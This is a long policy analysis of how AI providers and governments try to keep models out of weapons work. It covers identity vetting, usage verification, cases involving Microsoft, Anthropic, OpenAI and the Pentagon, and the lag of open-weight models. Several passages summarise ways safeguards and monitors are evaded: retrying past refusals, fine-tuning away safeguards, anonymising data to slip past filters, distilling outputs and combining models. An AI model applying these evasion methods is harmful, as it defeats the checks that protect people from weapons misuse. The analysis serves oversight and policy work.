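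Competition law raises a separate problem. A provider can usually refuse a customer on its own, but an agreement among competitors to refuse the same customer can be an illegal boycott. Each company would have to decide for itself how to respond to an alert, and the companies would have to avoid sharing prices and business plans. The Commerce Department's cloud proposal would have let companies share threat information despite its limits on access to identity records, but that alone would not have settled the competition question. Congress could settle it with a law like Section 314(b) for banks, limited to serious weapons risks.

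Shared alerts also spread mistakes. Suppose three providers serve the same million honest customers, and each independently flags 0.1% of them by mistake. If every provider acts only on its own alerts, about 3,000 customers lose at least one service and almost nobody loses all three. If each provider automatically closes any account that another has flagged, those 3,000 customers lose all three. Providers should therefore respond to an alert by questioning the customer, who should have a quick way to correct errors, and every alert should have an expiry date.

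### Who pays for the checks

Much of the burden of identity checks falls on honest customers. A start-up may have no clients for a verifier to call, and a security researcher may work alone under a pseudonym. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions and to people under 18. If individual verification fails, OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI removed some Blue users' access after fixing a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

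Providers can reduce this burden. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* describes sponsored access for eligible laboratories, which removes at least part of the financial barrier. Providers could also accept a reference from a university or professional body when an applicant has no company records, and have a person review refusals. Each alternative gives fraudsters another route to try, as the fraudulent education and research accounts showed, but without any alternatives, the most capable models would be available mainly to large organisations.

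Identity checks also put customers' privacy at risk. If a provider stores passport scans with customers' questions, a leak of both would do more harm than a leak of either alone. A journalist investigating an arms company might reasonably not want such a record to exist. A separate verification company could check the passport and tell the provider only that the customer had passed. This protects the documents better, but investigators would then need records from two companies to identify a customer.

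Verification also makes the accounts that pass it more valuable. A student could rent out a verified account, and the owners of a struggling consultancy could sell it along with its clean record. OpenAI's security keys make this less convenient, because the seller has to hand over a physical object or stay involved at every login. Limiting GPT-6 Cyber to approved internet addresses has a similar effect. Neither measure stops an account holder from typing in somebody else's questions and emailing back the answers, although a sudden change in the subject of the questions could give this away.

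### Vetting only the riskiest abilities

Providers can avoid many of these drawbacks by not checking most customers' identity. OpenAI says the safeguards in its cyber programme "rise with capability". Its general models remain available without Daybreak approval, and the strictest checks apply to the tools that could do the most damage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. It seems proportionate to ask a customer for a passport and a security key before relaxing that model's safeguards, but not before helping with a spreadsheet.

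Tiered access works best when few honest people need the restricted ability and most of those who do can show why. Much of the work on dangerous pathogens meets both conditions. Cybersecurity meets them less well, since many capable researchers have no employer to vouch for them. But once honest customers have verified themselves, a provider can refuse to help unfamiliar accounts with a step that weapons work requires, and those customers will lose little.

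For the armed drone, a provider could reserve a few subjects, such as bomb-release mechanisms and guiding a weapon onto a target, for customers with a defence licence. That would be an obstacle for the drone firm, which would have to produce a licence, borrow someone else's or do that part of the work without the model. But the firm could still use an ordinary account to ask about image recognition, route planning and batteries, which may make up most of the work.

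## Can anyone verify what a customer does with a model after access is granted?

A provider can identify a customer from a passport or a defence licence. To learn what the customer then does with the model, the provider needs some way to observe the work itself or to examine the customer's files, staff or finished products. Several methods make this partly possible. Two of the best-documented attempts involve armies, which hold secret information and can often refuse to answer questions.

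### Location, user and use

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorts checks on exported AI chips into three kinds. Location checks establish whether the chips are still where they should be. User checks establish who bought the computing power or has access to it, and use checks establish whether anyone is using it for a forbidden purpose. The report covers only methods that could be working within about a year.

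| Kind | Method | Status and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Location | On-site inspection | Exists, but needs a lot of staff |
| Location | Video tour directed by an auditor | Feasible soon; easier to stage than a visit, for example with AI-generated video |
| Location | Timing a chip's replies to servers in known places | Feasible soon with features that chips already have; reveals little while chips are in transit or storage |
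| User | Automated search of company filings for hidden owners | Feasible now; screens buyers before a sale but cannot monitor them afterwards |
| Use | Comparing the declared use with public records of the customer's business | Feasible now; tests only whether the declaration is plausible |

The timing method works because signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore queries a chip and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A smuggler who had moved the chip to Beijing, some 4,400 km away, could not make the reply arrive that fast. The chip also signs its reply with a secret key, which makes it hard for a decoy near the server to answer instead.

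No such limit exists for verifying use. The drone firm would pass the comparison with public records because it does survey crops. Private auditors could look more closely, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips could give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. Like a government's end-use visit, such an inspection would not show what the chips had been computing.

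Cloud services offer more opportunities to check. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, point out that a chip seller's control over the user ends at the first sale, whereas a cloud company can keep verifying its customers and cut off their access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how customers accumulate and use computing power over time.

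### What each method can prove

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs | What an account asked and what the model answered | What anyone did with the answer |
| Audit rights in the contract | What the customer's files and staff reveal during the audit | Work that the customer keeps elsewhere |
| Terms passed on to resellers and subcontractors | That each company made the same promise | Whether any of them kept it |
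| Provider's staff on site | How the people around them use the model | Work in other rooms or above their clearance |
| Service only from the provider's cloud | That requests pass through filters the provider controls | The purpose of a request that passes |
| Signed records of software | Which model and filters ran on a machine | Why somebody ran them |
| Classification of computing workloads | Roughly what kind of computing took place, and how much | What the work was about |

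An audit is more useful when the auditor also has the provider's logs. Suppose a fifth of the drone firm's requests serve its weapons project. If the auditor picks 20 requests at random and asks to see the work each one supported, there is about a 99% chance that at least one concerns the weapon (1 − 0.8^20). The firm would need a believable crop-survey file for each weapons request in the sample. It can easily produce one for a question about batteries, so the audit would mainly expose requests that fit the cover story badly.

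A chip produces a signed record by computing a short fingerprint of the software loaded on it and signing that fingerprint with its secret key. A verifier then compares the fingerprint with that of the approved model and filters. A match would show that the customer had not removed a filter, which matters when the model runs on somebody else's servers.

More ambitious designs would also check the work itself. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes using devices to tap a data centre's network cables and repeating computations to confirm that the declared work matches the traffic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers hardware that could verify how many chips a customer has connected. These tools could help show that a data centre was training a large model when its operator claimed it was answering customers'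 questions. They would not distinguish a model that recognises wheat from one that recognises tanks unless an auditor could also examine the data.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2025 Microsoft twice investigated Israel's defence ministry, which rents storage and AI services from its Azure cloud, and reached different conclusions. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that its own staff and an outside firm had investigated reports that the military was using its technology to target people in Gaza. After interviewing dozens of employees and reviewing documents, they had found no evidence of this or of any breach of Microsoft's terms. Microsoft also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government clouds supplied by other companies.

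On 6 August the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of phone calls, collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid this, and the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's storage and AI services.

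*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message from Microsoft's president to employees (Smith, 2025), explains that the investigators reviewed the company's own business records, such as financial statements and emails, without opening the ministry's files. These records showed that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account. But no one can tell from a storage bill whether the files are phone calls, or whose calls they are. Smith acknowledges that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

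The second investigation had a specific allegation to test, which is probably why its result differed from the first's. A reviewer who knows which unit, data centre and type of file to ask about can learn something from a bill that would otherwise look routine.

Microsoft also acted without waiting for complete proof. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. This put the burden of explanation on the customer, as some export rules on drones do. An AI provider that has promised not to read a customer's prompts could likewise ask the customer to explain its use, though an honest customer doing secret work might be unable to answer.

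Unit 8200 seems to have kept its data. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes the *Guardian*'s report that the unit appeared to move the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the newspaper's first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the *Guardian*.

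Microsoft has since promised closer review before it signs national security contracts, clearer guidance for staff, and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. These measures should expose some problems earlier, but they depend on somebody noticing a problem, because Microsoft still does not read the customer's files in this type of investigation.

### Claude inside Palantir's platform

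Microsoft ran the servers, but Anthropic has less access when its Claude models reach the military through Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies. Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 that Claude was available on Palantir's AI platform. The platform runs on Amazon's cloud, in an environment accredited to Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for data classified up to secret. Palantir is the integrator, meaning it builds the model into a larger system and deals with the final customer.

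The companies that run the military's platforms have agreed by contract to Anthropic's restrictions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's role ends once it has supplied the model. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or shut down a deployed copy. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model's behaviour before using it, but these tests don't check how the military then uses the model.

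In February 2026, Axios reported in *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* that the military had used Claude during the American raid on Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would not comment on whether Claude had been used, but said that any use had to comply with its policies. A source told Axios that the company was confident the military had always complied. Since Anthropic cannot read the prompts, that confidence presumably rested on what the Pentagon or its contractors had said.

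A supplier can damage its relationship with a customer just by asking about an operation. An official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) claimed that Anthropic had raised the raid in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied having discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners outside routine technical conversations. When the Pentagon later labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it complained, among other things, that an unnamed executive had questioned a military use of Claude in a conversation with a software vendor. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's chief executive had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

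A provider in this position has to get its information from an integrator whose business depends on the customer. The integrator could send the provider regular summaries, such as how often a filter flagged requests about targeting, without revealing any operation. The risk scores that Claude Gov records, which Anthropic cannot currently read, could supply some of the data for these summaries.

Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic also relied on its lack of access in court, where it argued that it had no "kill switch". A provider with enough access to verify use might also learn military secrets, so a customer with serious secrets will want it to have as little access as possible. A provider that could stop a forbidden use might also stop a lawful operation by mistake.

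The provider could also approve sensitive uses one at a time. A Pentagon official said that Anthropic proposed a similar arrangement in December 2025, in which the department would call for permission in real time if it needed an exception to one of the company's firm limits. Microsoft approved some requests and refused others when it gave Israel emergency help to rescue hostages after the attacks of 7 October 2023. Case-by-case approval can work for a few unusual requests, but it would be far too slow for thousands a day, and the provider would still know only the customer's stated purpose.

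### OpenAI's filters and cleared staff

OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon gives the company much more ability to check how its models are used, because it runs its own filters and has security-cleared engineers and researchers involved. OpenAI sets limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, and some parts of these limits are much easier to verify than others.

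The contract prohibits anyone from "intentionally" using the system to monitor Americans. A filter might flag a request to match a named American with a list of phone calls. But if an analyst replaces the names with numbers before uploading the records, neither the filter nor an engineer reading the request could easily tell whose calls they are. Intent is even harder to verify, because an analyst may collect data on Americans by accident while looking for someone else.

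The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI can check this commitment more easily than a limit on purpose, because it restricts who can use the service, and users need accounts. An officer elsewhere in the department could still ask a question on an agency's behalf, which uses the same method as the drone firm's front consultancy.

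The contract requires human approval for high-stakes decisions wherever law or policy requires it. OpenAI's filters can check the model's recommendation, but the approval happens afterwards, so the request would look the same whether an officer studied the recommendation for an hour or accepted it in two seconds. An engineer in the room might notice the difference.

OpenAI's best technical argument is that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon's own computer, which a cloud-only contract does not permit. This is convincing for a drone that has to keep flying when an enemy jams its radio, but less so for a weapon with a reliable data link, which could send images to the cloud and receive instructions. OpenAI would, however, have a chance of noticing that traffic. The argument also does not cover code that a model writes in the cloud and an engineer later installs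 on a drone.

Cleared staff can supply context that a filter lacks, but their clearances require secrecy. An engineer who sees a possible violation may not be allowed to describe it to managers who lack clearance. Microsoft had a similar problem and is reviewing how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. OpenAI does not specify how many requests its staff read, or what they may report to uncleared colleagues.

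No outside auditor has confirmed that the arrangement works. OpenAI's description covers the design but not any results. If the government broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract, though it does not expect this to happen. Doing so would mean acting against a major customer on its own evidence and at its own expense.

### How the United States monitors its allies

The United States has long relied on friendly governments' promises to use American weapons only for agreed purposes, keep them secure, and not pass them on without permission. Pentagon staff at embassies monitor compliance, and the State Department investigates possible violations. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined how well this system works.

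By February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking 158 possible violations, most of them reported since 2019. The State Department had told Congress about three violations in that time. The others may not have been real violations, and some were probably trivial, since the Pentagon's rules count even a missing lock on a storeroom as a possible breach. But the law requires the State Department to tell Congress promptly when a substantial violation "may have occurred", and for most of the incidents the department could not show that anyone had considered whether they met that standard.

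The monitoring is much better at locating objects than at detecting how armies use them. Embassy staff count missiles by serial number and inspect the seals on their containers. One official noticed markings on American vehicles that suggested their owner had transferred them to an unauthorised military unit. But GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon had not designed these checks to detect forbidden uses. In 12 of the incidents, officials learned of the problem from the news or social media, as Microsoft had, and in 15 the foreign partner reported it.

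Many investigations then stalled. Of the 53 open cases, 23 had reached the State Department more than three years earlier. One concerned the alleged transfer of a military vehicle to a terrorist organisation, and the official responsible did not remember it. GAO also looked more closely at 12 incidents involving 12 foreign partners. While these incidents were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the same partners.

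In one of the 12 cases, officials suspected that a partner had used an aircraft for an unauthorised purpose, but the State Department decided there had been no violation because the sale agreement had never clearly defined the permitted uses. Even perfect monitoring of an AI customer would likewise be of little use if the contract didn't make clear what counts as a breach.

These findings cover only transfers between governments, but most American arms exports are commercial sales, as an arms-trade campaigner points out in The Intercept's *The State Department Isn't Telling Congress* (2025). The State Department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still lists every one as open. In December 2025 the department said it had stopped using a separate process for investigating harm to civilians involving American weapons, because no law required the process and the department lacked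 the resources. The next month it told GAO that it still tracks such incidents when reviewing arms sales.

An AI provider would have an advantage over the embassy staff because it can record every request to a model it hosts, whereas the staff get no automatic report when someone fires a missile. The larger difficulty in the arms cases was that officials often did nothing about possible violations they knew of. Providers selling to allied governments will face the same commercial and diplomatic pressure not to investigate suspicions.

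### Where verification stops

No method of monitoring the model can track an answer after somebody copies it. If the drone firm asks for image-recognition code, the provider can log the request, the answer and the time. An engineer can then copy the code to a memory stick and install it on an armed drone in another building. The provider's records would be complete but contain no sign of misuse.

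Restricting the service to the provider's cloud does not help with this. A signed record does not help either, because it would correctly confirm that the approved model wrote the code with the approved filters in place. Staff on site might see the engineer copy the file, but customers copy files routinely. A provider could forbid copying, and a military network might enforce the ban for a few documents, but most customers buy a model to use its answers elsewhere.

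After deleting their ordinary logs, providers could keep a compact fingerprint of each long piece of code for several years. The fingerprints would take up less space than the logs and expose less of the customer's work. If an investigator later recovered code from a crashed drone, a matching fingerprint would connect the weapon to an account. The firm could avoid a match by rewriting the code, perhaps with another model, and fingerprints couldn't trace advice that an engineer had read and remembered.

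### What remains checkable

Misuse is easier to prove when a model runs inside a weapon than when someone only uses its answers. The weapon has to carry the model's weights, so an investigator who captures the weapon may be able to recover them and compare them with the provider's copy. If the provider offers that model only from its own cloud, finding the weights in a weapon would show that somebody had stolen them or broken the terms. Investigators would still have to obtain the weapon, and encryption could make the weights hard to read.

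A weapon that depends on a hosted model is easier to detect and to stop. It has to keep sending requests, perhaps with aerial images, and the provider can cut it off. Careful weapons makers will avoid this dependence, partly because an enemy could cut the connection too.

Long projects also need continuing service. A team that wants help after each failed test has to keep returning to the provider, which can ask new questions each time or require an audit before renewing the contract. This gives even Anthropic some influence over military users. A deployed copy of Claude does not update itself, so a customer that wants a better model has to get it from Anthropic, which could decline to supply it but could not withdraw the old one.

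Governments could agree to check each other's AI, but the places with the clearest evidence are often the hardest to enter. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that verifying rules for AI in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort and specialised hardware. It predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. An army might let foreign inspectors count the chips in a data centre, but it is much less likely to let them examine the software in its missiles.

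## What can a restriction achieve when capable models can be downloaded?

Filters, audits and identity checks work only while the customer depends on the provider, and someone who has downloaded an open-weight model no longer does. The developer can forbid weapons work in the licence, as Meta did with its Llama models, but has few ways to enforce the ban.

### A licence without an account

A developer cannot monitor or recall downloaded copies of a model, so it has to rely on the model's own refusals, which users can often remove with further training. The UK's AI Security Institute had little need for such training when it tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

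The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, says users can strip the safeguards from a recent model by the Chinese company Zhipu for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They can also adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, which makes copies hard to trace.

Some licences contain no weapons clause. The standard definition of open source, which appears in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), rules out discrimination against "fields of endeavor". A licence that bans weapons work does not meet this definition, so a developer who wants to call a model open source has to let arms makers use it.

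### Military users who did not hide

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built on Llama 2 to process intelligence and inform military decisions. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Chinese army's leading research body, the Academy of Military Science. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reports that ChatBIT incorporated only 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved. Meta had an interest in playing the project down, but the ChatBIT paper did not say whether anyone had put the chatbot into service. Two researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, separately described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming from aircraft.

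Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy. The researchers' names and employers were public by then, so Meta knew more about them than a provider usually learns about a customer who mislabels their use. But it had no account to close. It could perhaps have sued, though it is hard to imagine a Chinese court ordering an army institute to delete its copy.

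US defence agencies intended to follow Meta's licence, so they needed the exception that Meta announced in November 2024. Until then, the licence's ban on military use had probably restrained the American military more than the Chinese one.

Chinese military buyers now have capable models from their own country. Reuters reviewed Chinese research papers, patents and purchasing records and found a dozen military tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models, according to its report in The Jerusalem Post. The state arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could drive itself on combat-support missions. Beihang University filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to target other drones and light aircraft. Reuters could not establish whether all of these products existed.

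IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes later purchasing notices that show why downloadable models suit an army. A project announced in May 2026 required four families of Chinese models to run on an internal military network with no internet connection. A July notice asked for DeepSeek at a training range for cyber attacks. The congressional committees that found these notices did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

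Nobody in these cases had to lie about the end use. The ChatBIT researchers published their affiliations and the army advertised what it wanted.

China's military apparently received some help beyond downloadable models. A US official quoted in Taipei Times (2025) said that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence services, and had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports a congressman's claim that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical assistance. If the claim is right, Nvidia helped improve models that the military later used, and this could have happened without anyone lying to Nvidia about their purpose.

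### How far behind are open models?

The value of restricting a hosted model depends partly on how much better it is than the models anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. By this measure, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

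Other researchers estimate longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, measures the lag on its own index and averages it over several months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI researcher Barry, covers only cybersecurity, as AISI's work does. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis, compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with published questions and some with private ones.

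| Source | What it compares | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days; 177 days for the best American model, Amazon's Ergo |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Four months on average since January |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | Six to seven months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 |
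| *How far behind are open models?* | Public and private benchmarks | Four to six months on public ones, eight to ten on private ones |

The last row suggests that headline figures overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers prepare their models for tests whose questions they can see. Closed models may also be further ahead than they appear, since companies may have stronger models they have not released.

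None of these comparisons measures how much a model helps with designing weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. The comparisons are a rough guide to how long a weapons maker would have to wait, though they are the best available.

### What a few months mean to a project that takes years

Suppose a drone programme has three one-year stages, and each stage needs an ability that hosted models gain just as the stage begins. Suppose also that open models gain each ability three months later.

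| Stage | With hosted models | With open models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Months 0 to 12 | Months 3 to 15 |
| 2 | Months 12 to 24 | Months 15 to 27 |
| 3 | Months 24 to 36 | Months 27 to 39 |

The programme finishes three months late rather than nine because open models improve while the team is working. With a seven-month gap it would finish seven months late, adding about a fifth to the schedule. These are close to the worst cases. If open models can already do everything the programme needs, the gap causes no delay, and they can probably already answer much of what the drone firm wants to know about batteries and image recognition.

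A less reliable model could delay the team by more than the wait itself. If its mistakes made every stage take 10% longer, the programme would lose another 3.6 months. Benchmark gaps are weak evidence of this delay, because they measure when a model reached a score, not how much of an engineer's time its mistakes waste.

A few months can matter much more in cybersecurity. Anthropic at first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the defenders' head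 start was real, because a repaired flaw stays repaired. No equivalent repair protects against armed drones, though an army that knows it needs jammers can use a few extra months to buy them.

### When the buyer can go elsewhere

Export controllers have long worried about foreign availability, meaning that a control achieves little when the buyer can get an equal product from another country. Under American regulations, a foreign product meets the test only if it is of comparable quality and the buyer can get enough of it to make the control ineffective. A machine tool might fail on quantity if the foreign factory makes only ten a year. Model weights can be copied without limit, so for AI the argument is mostly about quality and about who has the computers to run the models.

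*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) applies similar reasoning to Anthropic's restricted cyber model. Extended to weapons, the argument is that checks on hosted models burden only honest customers. A licensed engineer must submit documents and wait, and a toxicologist gets refusals, while a weapons maker downloads a model that is nearly as good. Export law does little to stop this because it generally exempts published software.

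The behaviour of some weapons makers is evidence that a restriction can still achieve something when capable models can be downloaded. In 2026 Anthropic found people using Claude for rockets and attack drones, although they could have downloaded a model that nobody monitors. Presumably Claude was better or more convenient. But Anthropic's records would not include weapons makers who were content with an open model.

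Downloadable models may also depend on the restricted ones. According to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found military researchers using American models' answers to train smaller models that run locally. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of Chinese developers' apparent progress to such copying, though the amount is hard to establish and the committee was arguing for tougher measures. To the extent that the committee is right, a provider that stops copying on its own service also holds back the models that its customers could download instead, whereas ordinary controls on machine tools do not hold back foreign factories that make substitutes.

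### Do cost, support and reliability still hold anyone back?

Open models can be inexpensive to use. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable. But these prices are for a hosted service, and a customer who wants no outside records has to supply the hardware. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 14 Nvidia H100 chips, so the drone firm would probably need two eight-chip servers. These would be a serious expense for a small company, but they would provide only about 2% of the computing power at which the American rule on foreign data centres begins to apply.

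The firm could use a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards catch up with the leading ones within a year. In the three-stage example, this lag would delay the programme by up to a year, and a firm with a contract to fulfil might well pay to avoid that.

Lack of support is a weaker obstacle than suppliers suggest. An Nvidia spokesman told Reuters that using restricted chips for military purposes would be "a nonstarter, without support, software, or maintenance". Yet Reuters found 35 patent applications from a Chinese military university and other defence-linked universities that mentioned Nvidia's restricted A100 chips. A patent application does not show that a weapon works, but the researchers had evidently managed to use the chips. A large army can also get help from a domestic developer, which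 DeepSeek allegedly provides, while the small drone firm would have to fix its own problems.

Closed models may keep an advantage in reliability for longer. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, predicts that businesses will increasingly adopt open models for repetitive automation. Designing a new weapon is not repetitive, so the larger gap between open and closed models on private benchmarks matters here. Like those benchmarks, a weapons engineer's work poses problems that the developer did not prepare the model for.

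A restriction is useful roughly to the extent that the hosted model outperforms the best model the buyer can download and run. It achieves almost nothing for a question about batteries, but possibly a good deal for an ability that only two or three closed models have. This favours concentrating checks on the most capable models and relaxing them once open models catch up, which also spares honest customers. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it objected that several weaker models could reproduce the finding behind the government's order of June 2026.

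The supply of open models could also shrink. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that China has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open models in 2026 and decided against it. Neither measure would recall copies people already have, but weapons makers who relied on new releases would fall further behind.

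### Testing models that people use together

A weapons maker can use open and hosted models together, which a comparison between them overlooks. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* shows that people can combine a weaker open model with a stronger restricted one to do harmful work that neither would do as well alone. This weakens the foreign-availability argument, because an open model too weak to replace the hosted one can still make the hosted one more useful to a weapons maker.

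Developers usually test each model alone before release. Such a test can show that a model refuses forbidden requests, but not how much the model adds to the tools a customer already has. The result can also go out of date when another company releases an open model. A provider could instead test its model alongside the best open-weight one available, but it would have to repeat the test after each important open-weight release, even if its own model had not changed.
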